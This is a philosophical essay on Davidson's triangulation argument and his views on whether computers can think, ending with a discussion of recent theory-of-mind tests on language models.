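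If the argument succeeds, it also provides an answer to scepticism. Davidson assumed that people who communicate know their own minds, the minds of others and the world they share, which are the three varieties of knowledge in his title. Someone who wondered whether anything existed outside her own mind could then infer from her ability to wonder that something does. Ludwig remarks that Davidson's assumption needs further argument, since people who communicate might have true beliefs about these things without having knowledge.

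The triangulation argument works only if the basic facts fix what a thought is about for two interacting creatures but not for a solitary one. If those facts are insufficient in both cases, nobody thinks, which is absurd. If they are sufficient in both, a creature doesn't need a partner to think.

### Two people watching the news

Ludwig thinks the contrast fails. Suppose two people are watching the television news and both cry out at once. Their cries have many common causes, including the light from the screen, the screen itself, the signal in the cable, the camera in the studio and the flood the reporter is commenting on. It doesn't help if they watch every evening, because there will be light, a signal and a studio every evening. Davidson once suggested choosing "the nearest mutual cause". Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, replies that the nearest mutual cause of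 the cries is the light in front of the screen, though the viewers are presumably exclaiming about the flood.

The television system's causal chain is easy to trace because people built it, but Ludwig points out that there is a similar chain behind anything two people can react to. A carpenter made the table, for example, and the planks came from a tree. Triangulation rules out the firing of the child's nerves as what the child's thought is about, because it has no effect on the teacher, but it doesn't rule out any of these more distant causes.

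Triangulation may also leave open which kind of thing a thought is about. Suppose the girl says "cow" when she sees cows and also when she sees horses at dusk. She may be making mistakes in poor light, or she may be responding correctly to things of the kind "cow, or horse at dusk". That kind is odd, but Ludwig argues that an interpreter who has only the basic facts to go on is not entitled to favour the kinds that seem natural to him. If her teacher also says "cow" when he sees horses at dusk, his presence doesn't help decide between the two descriptions.

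Davidson answered that "it is we who class cow appearances together". We do so because of the way we are made, and we find some of other people's responses similar for the same reason. This is surely how people actually interpret one another. Ludwig objects that what we find similar is a psychological fact about us, and so not one of the basic facts. If interpretation depends on it, the argument no longer starts from the basic facts alone.

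The answer also assumes that the creature we are interpreting sorts things as we do. This empirical assumption is reasonable for Karla, who has a human body and upbringing. But an animal that navigates by sensing magnetic fields might sort things quite differently, and so might a chatbot.

Davidson accepted much indeterminacy elsewhere, including Quine's claim that nothing settles whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Ludwig and Montminy both ask why he would not also accept the ambiguity in the solitary creature's case.

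Montminy goes further and argues that Robinson's word would remain ambiguous even after he met another islander, Friday. An interpreter could take Robinson's word "banana" to refer to the stimulations that bananas are disposed to produce in us, and "is ripe" to mean "comes from something ripe". Montminy defines these stimulations so that they are present wherever there is a banana and nowhere else, so "This banana is ripe" is true in exactly the same circumstances on this strange interpretation as on the ordinary one. If Robinson says that he and Friday are reacting to a common cause, the strange interpretation can accommodate that too.

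One might object that nobody could think about stimulations from bananas without first being able to think about bananas. Montminy replies that the objector is relying on his own word "banana", which someone could interpret in the same strange way. He concludes that we can have thoughts despite the ambiguity. But if that is right, ambiguity is no reason to deny that Robinson has thoughts either, and the fourth step of the argument no longer supports the conclusion.

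### Settling a disagreement

Claudine Verheggen, who has defended the triangulation argument at length, accepts some of this. She separates two questions that Davidson asked about the cause of a response: how far away it is, and which aspect of it matters. She thinks the question about distance is not a real problem, since we can rightly describe even a creature that never triangulates as reacting to features of its environment. The question about aspect is harder. Someone who says "Gavagai", a word Quine invented, as a rabbit runs past may mean "furry thing", "four-legged thing", "cute thing" or "rabbit". Her responses, however regular, fit all of these meanings, and so do those of two people or two lionesses.

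Verheggen argues that if passive reactions cannot select an aspect, the speaker must help select it by determining which causes count as similar. This cannot depend only on what strikes the speaker as similar, or she could never apply a word wrongly and it would have no meaning. So she needs to distinguish what is the same from what only seems the same to her, which requires the concept of objectivity.

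Verheggen holds that only people who talk to each other can have that concept. In the book she wrote with Robert Myers, *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), she imagines two people who have been picking blackberries from a certain bush. They come to a bush with no berries on it. One says it is the same bush and the berries have gone, and the other says they took a wrong turning. Neither can settle the dispute just by declaring who is right. They have to work out together what each of them means and what is in front of them, and in doing so they discover that how things are may differ from how one of them thinks they are.

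On this account, people fix what their words are about and acquire the concept of objectivity through the same conversations. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, says that people accomplish the two tasks "in tandem", and admits that Davidson never explicitly said this. Most commentators had found two separate arguments in his essays, one about objects of thought and one about error.

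Her version gives a reason for Davidson's mostly unargued claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. A creature without that concept could not help determine which aspects of the world its responses concern, so it would have no beliefs with definite content, whether or not it could be surprised.

Verheggen requires a speaker to fix the meanings of only some of her words through triangulation. The speaker can then learn others by explanation, so she can mean table by "table" without ever having stood in front of a table with another person.

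### The frozen pond

Verheggen also describes a solitary berry-picker who comes to a bare bush where she expected fruit. The picker might conclude that the berries have gone or that she has lost her way. Verheggen objects that whichever conclusion the picker draws will be right according to her, because she has nobody else to answer to, and so she would have no real distinction between correct and incorrect.

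It is hard to see why the berry-picker is free to decide as she likes. Montminy imagines a Robinson who has always found that stones sink when he throws them into the pond. One day the pond has frozen over, and the stone bounces. Nobody is there to contradict him, but he did not decide that the stone would bounce, and no later decision of his will make it sink. Ludwig likewise asks whether wrong decisions don't have consequences for someone who acts on them. If the berry-picker decides that she took a wrong turning and walks back to find the right bush, she may find no bush there.

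In *Triangulation*, the berry-picker has a map of the wood that marks the distances between trees in paces. The next tree will be where the map puts it if an animal has eaten the berries, but not if she is lost. She cannot prove either explanation beyond all doubt, but scientists cannot conclusively verify their theories either, and Davidson did not ask for proof.

Verheggen answers that such examples take too much for granted, since anyone who describes Robinson as expecting a stone to sink has already given him thoughts about stones. In Verheggen's view, though, it remains open whether the berry-picker is thinking about the same bush or about something else. *Triangulation* rejects this complaint. Davidson makes the controversial claim that solitary creatures cannot meet a certain condition, so his critics may test it by provisionally supposing that Robinson thinks and then seeing whether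 he meets the condition. Davidson and Verheggen do the same when they describe the people at the blackberry bush as arguing from the outset.

Verheggen grants this in her reply to Ludwig. She too supposes that the solitary creature has thoughts, and says she is arguing by *reductio ad absurdum*, supposing this in order to derive a contradiction from it. She argues that if the creature had thoughts, it would need the concept of objectivity, which it could not get because it could never settle a disagreement with itself objectively. So neither side is begging the question. They still disagree about whether the creature could settle such a disagreement, and the frozen pond counts against Verheggen's claim that it could not.

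Friday may still contribute something that the pond does not, because he can dispute what Robinson meant by "stone". But his objections help only if Robinson recognizes them as objections rather than more noise. *Triangulation* asks how a creature that could not grasp conflicting views on its own would come to grasp them when another creature with the same limitation started making sounds at it.

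### Robin and Friday

In his 2020 paper, Ludwig invents a solitary creature who is harder to dismiss. By a quantum fluke, some sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form an exact physical duplicate of a living person, whom he calls Robin. Like Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson that Davidson said had no thoughts, Robin has no past. She behaves just as the original person would have if left there asleep. She seems to look for food and build a shelter. At a bare blackberry bush she makes sounds just like an English speaker complaining that some animal has eaten the berries, and she lays out rocks on the beach in the shape of the word "HELP".

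In a second version of the story, a duplicate of the original person's best friend, Friday, appears on the far side of the island. He and Robin meet, and when she makes her remark about the berries, he seems to tell her that she is mistaken, because last week's bush stood next to a different rock. Ludwig asks what their behaviour together has that would justify attributing thoughts, and that Robin's behaviour lacked when she was alone.

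We would naturally interpret Robin as a speaker of English. Suppose that a wildly different interpretation fits her equally well, and that we therefore deny that she has definite thoughts. Before she meets Friday, there should be a matching wild interpretation of him. Ludwig expects that when the two begin to talk, their wild interpretations will mesh just as their English ones do. If so, their conversation doesn't rule out the wild interpretations. Ludwig doesn't prove that they must mesh, but the burden of proof is on Davidson, who claims that the pair has something that Robin lacks.

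Verheggen replies that Ludwig has misunderstood the project. He compares the patterns of behaviour of one creature and of two as a neutral observer from outside, and she thinks no such observer could solve the aspect problem in either case. We could not even interpret Robin and Friday without talking to them. People fix the meanings of their words by taking part in conversations, and Verheggen says that we can describe how they do so only "from within". Imagining that solitary Robin utters sounds we can readily interpret as English, with no clue to how she came to have a language, begs the question against Davidson.

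Ludwig does not explain how Robin could have come to mean anything. But he asked only that a difference in thought go along with some relevant difference in behaviour and surroundings, as Davidson himself believed, and not for a description of meaning in non-mental terms. Verheggen can point to the conversations, which are a difference in behaviour, but her reply does not explain why they would matter if a wild interpretation fitted them too.

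### Is the argument circular?

Verheggen admits that her account is circular in one way. Speakers fix the meanings of their words by talking to each other, but we can think of them as doing this only if we think of them as already having a language. She denies that the circle is vicious, because the account states conditions that anyone who means something must satisfy. It does not try to explain how anyone first acquired language, or to build meaning out of something else. A conceptual account may be circular in this way, just as someone may explain buying in terms of selling. But the circle makes it harder to show that a given creature fails the conditions, since describing an exchange as a conversation already credits its participants with thoughts.

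Ludwig's charge of circularity concerns a premise he calls Determination, that something we can specify independently determines what our thoughts are about. Davidson supported it by pointing out that language is public, so other people must be able to work out what a speaker means. This support extends to thoughts only if thinking depends on language, which the triangulation argument was meant to prove. Someone who believes that creatures can think without language can agree that meanings are public and still hold that having thoughts is a fundamental fact about some creatures, which nothing further determines.

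Verheggen responds that philosophers should not give up too soon on explaining what it is for words and thoughts to have their content. She also thinks that the argument, once complete, supports the claim that meaning is public, because two people can triangulate only on things available to both of them. Her first point is a good reason to look for an explanation, but it does not show that one exists. Her second holds only if the argument succeeds. Readers who share Davidson's interpretationism will grant him the premise anyway, but others still need a reason to accept it.

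### Now, once, or not yet

The conclusion that thought requires triangulation can mean three things. It may mean that a creature can think only while it is interacting with another, or only if it has done so at some time, or only if it is capable of doing so. They give different verdicts on familiar cases:

| Thought requires | Someone in conversation | Defoe's Crusoe, alone after his shipwreck | Montminy's Robinson, alone from birth |
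|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction now | Can think | Cannot think | Cannot think |
| Interaction at some time | Can think | Can think | Cannot think |
| The capacity for it | Can think | Can think | Can think, if he could talk with a visitor |

Davidson held that a thinker must have interacted with others at some time, though not necessarily now, since people can still think when they are alone. He wrote that a speaker needs a causal history that "traces back, directly or indirectly, to triangular experiences". Montminy calls a similar position the strong community view, and adds that the creature must still be able to triangulate, because someone who once interacted with others might later lose all capacity for thought. His moderate community view requires only the ability to triangulate.

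Montminy compares two occasions. The day before Robinson first meets Friday, he looks at a banana and says "banana". Some time after they meet, he does exactly the same. According to the strong view, only the second remark is about a banana. But Davidson did not claim that meeting Friday changes how Robinson pays attention to fruit, so the two occasions differ only in what happened before them. Montminy sees no reason why that difference should matter.

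The idea that what Robinson's thoughts are about depends on whether he has met another person is not absurd in itself. A perfect forgery differs from a genuine banknote only in its history, and externalists already believe that what someone's thoughts are about depends on her past dealings with things. But it is easy to explain why it matters who printed a banknote. Davidson needs a similar explanation of why it matters whether Robinson has met somebody, when he has been dealing with bananas all his life.

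Interpretationism does not obviously give a reason to deny that Robinson has thoughts while he is alone on the island. An ideal interpreter could land there, start a conversation and attribute beliefs to him. Verheggen holds that radical interpretation is itself a case of triangulation, so an interpreter has to talk with a speaker and not just watch her. If that is right, it tells us how the visitor would find out what Robinson means. Davidson could reply that the visitor would learn only what Robinson means after they meet, and that he meant nothing before. Montminy considers this reply and sees no reason to accept it.

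Ludwig, who had doubted that the argument from error requires actual communication, suggests that Davidson require only the capacity to communicate here too. Verheggen answers that anyone who credits solitary Robin with thoughts still has to explain how Robin solved the problem of aspects, or why Robin did not need to. Verheggen's question is fair, but it is just as hard to answer for the pair.

A week-old infant will be able to talk in a few years if people talk to her, but Davidson was sure that she has no thoughts yet. So "capacity" cannot include everything that a creature might one day learn to do. Robinson qualifies only because Montminy gives him an adult's verbal habits from the start, so he could answer a visitor on the day she landed. By the same standard, an untrained neural network would not qualify, even if training would one day enable it to hold a conversation.

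## What did Davidson say a computer would need in order to think?

In 1990 Davidson published two essays about a computer that answers questions in good English. In "Turing's Test" he asked whether its answers could show that it thinks. In "Representation and Interpretation" he asked what engineers would have to add to a computer before it could have thoughts, and what a person could lack and still have thoughts.

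### The woman, the computer and the pebble

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In Davidson's simplified version, an interrogator sits in front of two teleprinters, one printing a woman's replies and the other a computer's. The woman tries to help the interrogator find out which is which, while the computer is programmed to deceive him. The computer's score is the percentage of rounds in which he takes it for the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer could have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in five minutes, and Davidson thought he was probably right.

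Davidson pointed out that anyone can give this test to anything, even a pebble. The pebble would never reply, but an interrogator might take it for "an especially truculent woman".

Turing kept the contestants out of sight because he thought looks and voices were irrelevant to whether something thinks. Davidson had some sympathy with this. He said he would probably still believe his best friend could think if he discovered that the friend had hatched from an egg. He also defended Turing against the charge of behaviourism, arguing that Turing assumed only that evidence of thought must be available to other people, as everyone does when judging another person's mind.

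We usually know that a stranger thinks before we know any particular thing she thinks, because we can see that she is a human being. The teleprinters keep Turing's interrogator from seeing who or what is answering, so he can find out that the computer thinks only by finding out what it thinks. To do that, he has to know what it means by its words.

Davidson therefore dropped the woman from the test. In his Modified Test, the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking. Telling a computer from a person depends too much on how clever the person is, and tricks can fool even a shrewd interrogator for a while. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, describes a 1991 contest based on Turing's game in which five of the ten judges took a program called PC Therapist for a human. The judges accepted its whimsical replies although the conversation as a whole made little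 sense. Davidson also thought that an object might be thinking even if it was easy to tell from a person.

### Whose thoughts explain the replies?

Davidson thought it could hardly be an accident if the object in the Modified Test gave grammatical replies that fit the questions and each other and showed an apparent knowledge of the world. Somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for such replies, and the same replies from an English speaker would be no better evidence of that knowledge. The interrogator therefore has good reason to believe that thought lies behind the replies.

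The thought may not be the object's, though. Somebody might be reading the questions and typing answers into the machine. The experimenter can rule this out by truthfully telling the interrogator that nobody is doing so. Even then, a programmer who understands English may have decided in advance which words go with which things, and given the machine only rules for combining the words. The sentences would then have a meaning, but it would come from the programmer, and the machine would mean nothing by them.

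ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, comes close to this description. Akoğlan explains that it searched a user's message for keywords, broke the message into pieces and recombined them with words Weizenbaum had chosen, to produce replies like a psychotherapist's. Some users took it for a person. Weizenbaum's understanding of English and the users' readiness to find meaning in the replies are enough to explain why the replies made sense to them.

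Davidson had reasoned the same way about the heat-seeking missile, whose flight he explained by the thoughts of the people who built it. But he knew how people build missiles, while the interrogator doesn't know where the object's sentences come from. So at this point Davidson has shown only that the interrogator can't tell whether the object thinks from its replies.

Akoğlan compares this argument with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined himself in a closed room, following a handbook that tells him how to answer Chinese messages with Chinese characters. People outside believe he understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's to understand anything. Davidson also distinguished between arranging words correctly and meaning something by them, but he wanted the interrogator to see more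 of what goes on outside the machine rather than look inside it.

### Bringing the machine into the open

Davidson says we have two ways of learning what people mean, and neither is possible through a teleprinter. We can see that they are people and infer that they learned their language in the usual way, by dealing with the things it describes. Or we can watch them, as the castaway watches Karla, and work out how their words depend on what is happening around them.

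Davidson modified the test a second time by bringing the machine into view, so the interrogator can watch it respond to him and to their surroundings. If the machine prints "There is a cow in the field" while they are both looking at a field, the interrogator can ask again after the cow leaves to find out whether the machine's words depend on the cow or only on his question. The interrogator, the machine and the cow form the kind of triangle that Davidson thought necessary for communication.

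Davidson thought a computer would need a body that can cope with its surroundings. He rejected the fairly sharp line that Turing had hoped to draw between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. Turing had seen little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. For Davidson, the machine must respond to many of the features of the world that the interrogator notices, and the interrogator must be able to find out that it does. Large differences in perception, size or mobility limit how well the two can communicate, and Davidson thought they limit thought as well. He did not require human sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people. He did not know how much like a person the machine would have to be, and he suggested treating thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

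### Dogs and cogs

Suppose the machine is in full view of the interrogator. Whenever a dog is nearby and he asks what it is, the machine answers "That's a dog", and all its other words seem to match his in the same way. If a person did this, the interrogator would rightly assume that she had learned the word by encountering dogs. But engineers could have given a computer a program and sensors that produce the same answer even if it had never been near a dog.

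Davidson explained why this matters with a case adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, similar to that of Karla's duplicate and the animals that look like cows. A woman has never seen or heard of a dog, but she has lived among "cogs", which look exactly like dogs and which she calls "dogs". When she first meets a real dog she says "That's a dog", just as we would, but she is mistaken. She is disposed to say the same things we are, and her word means something different only because of her past.

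Davidson concluded that a computer can't mean dog by the word "dog" if it has had no dealings with dogs and has no memory of any. He added that we have no reason to think such a computer means anything.

This last step goes beyond what the example shows. The woman's past settles which of two indistinguishable kinds of animal her word applies to. The computer has had no dealings with either kind, so its past doesn't settle whether its word applies to dogs or cogs. One could conclude either that the word means nothing or that it is less specific than ours and applies to any animal of that appearance. The second view is consistent with everything Davidson said about the woman.

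Davidson admitted that it is unclear what kind of history various thoughts require. He relied on cases where our intuitions are firm. Nobody born long after the American Civil War can remember it, and you don't know a person whom you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with. But remembering an event and knowing a person involve a relation to the past by definition. It is less obvious that believing there is a dog in front of you does.

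Davidson denied that any of this makes the mind of a machine unknowable. We can learn a lot about a person's past from a short look at her, but we may not be able to do this with a computer, so the interrogator must watch it long enough to observe some of its history. Doing so may also change the computer. If the interrogator spends a year showing it dogs, and it learns from them, it will have acquired the history it lacked. Turing had considered giving a machine sense organs and teaching it like a child as an efficient way to produce a mature thinker, but Davidson complained that Turing hadn't seen this as the only way.

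### What a thinker can do without

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson argued that an artificial object could in principle think and have beliefs, desires and intentions. He reasoned that a person is a physical object that works according to physical laws, so there is no reason why people could not one day design and build an exact copy of one. He then considered which features of a person the builders could leave out.

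The builders could ignore how people come into existence. Davidson remarked that people who believe God made everything must regard everything as an artefact, yet they still see their neighbours as persons. The builders could also use any material that would perform in the same way, including silicon or reconstituted orange juice. Davidson said he would not change his mind about the mental powers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett if he learned that Dennett was made of silicon chips.

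Davidson thought an object's size and shape would matter only if they made it too hard for the object to communicate its beliefs, feelings and intentions. He held that attitudes are by their nature states that we are equipped to interpret, and he wrote that "what we could not interpret is not thought". An interpretationist has to say something like this, but anyone else will find it strange to deny that something thinks just because it is too vast or too slow for us to talk to.

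Davidson held that nobody can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought somehow traces back causally to samples of them. So an artefact can have thoughts only if it is able to learn and has already learned a great deal from interacting with the world.

### Chess and the flight to London

A history of this kind would not be enough if the machine were good at only one thing. Davidson thought it was a metaphor to say that a computer plays chess. To play chess you have to want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and that takes a general idea of winning that covers other activities too. You also need to know what a rule is and be able to recognise some activities as games. And since you move a piece for a reason, you must want some outcome and believe that the move may bring it about.

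Davidson asked whether a chess computer meets even the most ordinary conditions for wanting something. A person's wish to win at chess competes with her other wishes and fades if she keeps losing. A chess program that has lost a thousand games plays the next one exactly as it would have played the first, unless somebody changes the program.

Davidson's example for beliefs was a timetable. We can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 a.m. The computer doesn't know this, because it knows nothing about flights or Turin, or even that Tuesday is a day. The machine represents the information, much as a printed timetable does, but given holism we can't interpret the machine as having that information.

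Davidson did not think this limited what engineers could achieve. He wrote that it would be easy enough to add what a flight is and where Turin is, and in principle to add everything else. He allowed that there might be technical obstacles. Perhaps nothing as small as a brain could work or learn as fast unless it was made of organic materials, or perhaps reasoning requires analogue devices, which work with continuously varying quantities. He set these possibilities aside because they did not interest him philosophically.

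He also argued that knowing a machine's program would not tell us whether it thinks or what it thinks. He thought Turing was right that the only test is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the machine, but wrong to hide most of what the interpreter needs to see.

### Swampman

Karla's interpreter knows nothing about her past, and he doesn't seem to need to. In *First Person Authority*, Davidson imagined two people with unrelated languages who are left alone to learn to communicate. It doesn't matter whether the speaker uses his native language, since his "past social situation is irrelevant". He only has to use his sounds consistently for things that he believes the other can see. Davidson was talking about the customs of the speaker's former community, so he could still consistently insist that the speaker must have had some dealings with the world. But the listener relies entirely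 on what happens between them now, so he would reach the same conclusions about a speaker with no past at all.

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined such a speaker. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

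Davidson still saw a difference. Swampman can't recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone. It can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because it did not learn the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. He did not see how it could have any thoughts. He added in a note that Swampman only needs time to acquire a history, and that its accidental creation is not the problem. In 1990 he told a shorter version of the story to make the same point about origin.

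Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig have objected that this contradicts what Davidson said about radical interpretation. An interpreter who met Swampman on its first day would find it exactly as easy to interpret as Davidson himself. If what an ideal interpreter could learn is all there is to learn, Swampman has thoughts, but if thoughts require a history, it has none. Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, agrees and thinks the conflict goes further than they saw. He calls an account of meaning response-dependent if it links a term's meaning, a priori, to the responses that a suitable subject could have, or did have, to the term in suitable conditions. He argues that Davidson held two incompatible accounts of this kind, and that the way to resolve the conflict is to explain how they differ. The difference between "could" and "did" seems important here, because radical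 interpretation makes meaning depend on how an interpreter could respond to a speaker, while the Swampman story makes it depend on how the speaker did respond to things in the past.

One could remove the contradiction by telling the ideal interpreter about Swampman's past, just as Byrne would tell the interpreter that a computer on Mars was controlling a body. But it is hard to see how she would use the information. When she interprets the woman who grew up among cogs, she can use the woman's past to decide which of two interpretations is right. Swampman's past gives her no reason to prefer another interpretation to the obvious one, so she would have to reject a successful interpretation without replacing it.

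Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains what Swampman lacks using the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's idea of a rooted property, one that a thing can have only if it also exists at some other time. Nobody can be divorced, for example, without having existed earlier. Leclerc counts recognising a friend and knowing what a word means as rooted properties. He also finds the story implausible because Swampman speaks fluently. To use a word in a new situation, a speaker has to judge that the situation is sufficiently like earlier ones, and Swampman has no earlier ones.

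Davidson could reply that Swampman's body is just like his own, so physics predicts that it will make the same sounds. Explaining the sounds by beliefs would then be useful without being true, as it was for the missile. But the missile had designers whose thoughts explained its behaviour, and Swampman had no designers, so its fluent English is an accident. Davidson would not believe that of the computer at the other end of the teleprinter.

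Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, doubt that we can learn much from cases as outlandish as this one. Richmond (2025) argues in *What Really Lives in the Swamp* that such cases can shed light even on science if we understand them as illustrations. Davidson put little weight on Swampman and said he could argue that thinkers need a history without science fiction. He argued that causal interactions between people and things connect words to the world, and that without them we could never find out what other people mean. As with Karla and the rain, a sentence that someone holds true only when she sees the moon is probably about the moon.

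This is a good explanation of how people come to mean things. But the interpreter uses only the speaker's disposition to hold the sentence true when the moon is there, and Swampman has that disposition from the start. So the argument shows that a speaker needs such dispositions, but not that they must come from past encounters with the moon.

### Missing thoughts and missing minds

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts much of what Davidson said about history but denies that a machine's history shows whether it thinks. He imagines Robo-John, which behaves just like a man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. Robo-John has never had a causal connection with Plato, so it can't be referring to him when it says "Plato was wise". Kuczynski also agrees with Davidson that Turing was wrong to regard the right behaviour as enough for thought. But he thinks Robo-John's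 history deprives it only of particular thoughts, such as those about Plato or water, not of the ability to think.

Kuczynski points to thoughts that involve no particular thing or substance. Someone who dreams about a pink elephant is not thinking of any actual elephant, but she is thinking, for instance, that a four-legged creature is moving about. He argues that a brain in a vat could think this too. To have the concept of a leg, it would only have to know what legs do. He says it would also be as good at mathematics as an identical brain in a body, and that a disembodied twin of Einstein's brain would obviously not be stupid.

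The dreamer is a poor test of Davidson's view, because she has seen legs and colours all her life. Davidson also did not require contact with everything a person can think about. He wrote that we can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, so long as our language as a whole is founded on direct dealings with things. Kuczynski concedes in a note that Davidson may never have explicitly stated the view under attack, that concepts consist in causal connections. A brain in a vat does test what Davidson said, because it has had no direct dealings with things. But Davidson would ask how the brain's thoughts about the function of legs come to be about standing and walking, and Kuczynski says only that it is hard to see how the brain could fail to know what legs do.

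Mathematics is a better case for Kuczynski. Karla's interpreter could identify "nicht" as her word for "not" from which sentences she accepted and rejected. An interpreter might similarly be able to work out from a machine's calculations that its symbols stand for numbers and addition, without ever seeing it respond to an object. Davidson therefore couldn't dismiss the machine just because it had never seen a number, but he would still ask whether a machine with only arithmetic could have the other beliefs and the concept of error that he thought any thinker needs.

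Kuczynski also says that if nothing could grasp a claim without causal ties to its surroundings, he would conclude that intelligence is not a matter of grasping claims. Davidson could accept this, because he was asking whether a computer has propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, not whether it is intelligent. A program that beats every human chess player may be intelligent in Kuczynski's sense without believing that it has won.

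### Computers since 1990

When Davidson asked what would have to be added to computers for them to think, he said he was speaking only of the computers he knew about. Some of his assumptions about them are not true of language models.

Davidson described a programmer who understands English and supplies the connections between words. Nobody does this for a language model, and its developers need not know every language in which it can answer. So no programmer's understanding explains its sentences the way Weizenbaum's helps to explain ELIZA's. The people who wrote the training text did understand what they were writing, and a critic can say that the model's words get their meaning only from those writers. In this form the argument from the Modified Test still holds, because good answers show that there is thought somewhere behind them without showing whose it is.

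The timetable example has aged more. A current chatbot that gives a departure time from Turin can also explain what a flight is, find Turin on a map and name the day after Tuesday. It has much of the basic information that Davidson said a system must contain before we could interpret anything in it as a belief. But he said only that this information was necessary, and he also required desires. A critic can grant that the model has more facts than any passenger and still question whether it has desires.

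Davidson also distinguished a computer that starts out with a program and sensors from one that has learned. Language models learn, and their developers can tell us, at least in outline, how. This matters because Davidson thought we have no basis for guessing how a computer acquired its dispositions unless somebody tells us or we watch it happen.

In 2024, Akoğlan applied Davidson's objection to language models, writing that they learn only from linguistic expressions and lack the hardware to take part in the physical world. She concluded that we can't yet tell whether they think. She suggested that robots, or models that take in more than text, might one day let us find out. Many models now take in images, but an uploaded photograph gives an interrogator much less to go on than watching the cow alongside the machine would.

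Davidson did not consider a machine that has never encountered a dog but has learned from more sentences about dogs than anyone could read in a lifetime. His computer with sensors had no past contact with dogs of any kind. A language model has had extensive contact with them, but until someone shows it a picture, all of that contact is through what people have written. Davidson allowed that a person can learn about the moon this way, provided that she has learned other words through direct contact with the things they refer to.

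## Do language models have the concept of a false belief?

Even if a language model's word "dog" refers to dogs, Davidson would still ask whether the model has the concept of objectivity, and so understands that what it says about a dog could be false. Anyone who has this concept can apply it to herself as well as to others, as Davidson did with the missing coin and Karla's interpreter did with her mistake about the rain.

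So we can look for four abilities in a model. It should be able to work out what a person with a false belief will do. It should be able to accept that a user believes something false without agreeing with her. It should retract its own answer when, and only when, the evidence counts against it. And it should distinguish how sure it is of an answer from whether the answer is right. Davidson made no such list, but all four abilities use the contrast he described.

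### Where will Alice look?

Psychologists have long tested whether children can attribute false beliefs. In one test, which van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) describe in *Large Language Models*, an experimenter shows a child a Smarties box with a pencil in it and asks what a friend who doesn't know the box would think is inside. The child has to distinguish her own belief about the contents from the friend's. Other tests use a story in which someone moves an object. In a version from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play, and then her sister Beth moves it to a red one. The question is where Alice will look first when she comes back.

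In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave written tests of this kind to language models and suggested that theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that GPT-3, an early model that passed the standard tests, failed when he changed the stories in ways that seem trivial to people. By 2024 the best models were doing better, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite a later paper by Kosinski and a study by Strachan and colleagues as evidence that these models match people on such tests or score almost perfectly. They add that many researchers take failures like those Ullman found as a sign that a model has memorised common patterns and lacks the underlying ability.

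Ullman's objection has lost some of its force since then. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. All four got the basic story about a moved object right, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the harder version, which asks what one character believes about another's belief. Because Ullman's stories might have been in the newer models' training data, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles, and the models got most of them right. But on two kinds of alteration, no model scored above 50%, and most scored zero.

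In one of the stories the models got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is out, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu can see as he comes in that the flower is gone. Claude's answer would have been right if the flower had been inside the chest.

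The researchers think the models fail here because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, not because the models can't reason about beliefs. This is a fair explanation, since a person who misheard the story and thought the flower was in the chest would give the same answer as Claude, and nobody would conclude that she had no concept of a false belief. The phrase "classic false belief task" is more worrying, since it suggests that the model recognised the type of story and supplied the usual ending. De Haan and colleagues noticed this too, but reply that recognising the type of story could not explain why newer models have also improved on other tests, such as explaining a character's white lie or sarcastic remark.

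*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test designed to rule out cruder short cuts. One character has a belief about a colour, another knows the true colour, and the model must say what the second thinks the first believes. Both colours appear in the text and the order of the clauses varies at random, so a model that copies a word or picks the most recent one will be right only half the time. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters and gave the true colour. Models also trained to follow instructions began to pass at about 7 billion parameters, and the most capable ones made no errors. The researchers warn that a base model might still carry out the right computation without showing it in its answer.

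Smaller models whose parameters are public are much less reliable. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of them on 192 short passages about moved objects, comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to the two possible locations as the next word. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model got 74.5 per cent of the passages right and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Larger models tended to do better. The researchers left out the strongest commercial models because their developers disclose too little about how they train them.

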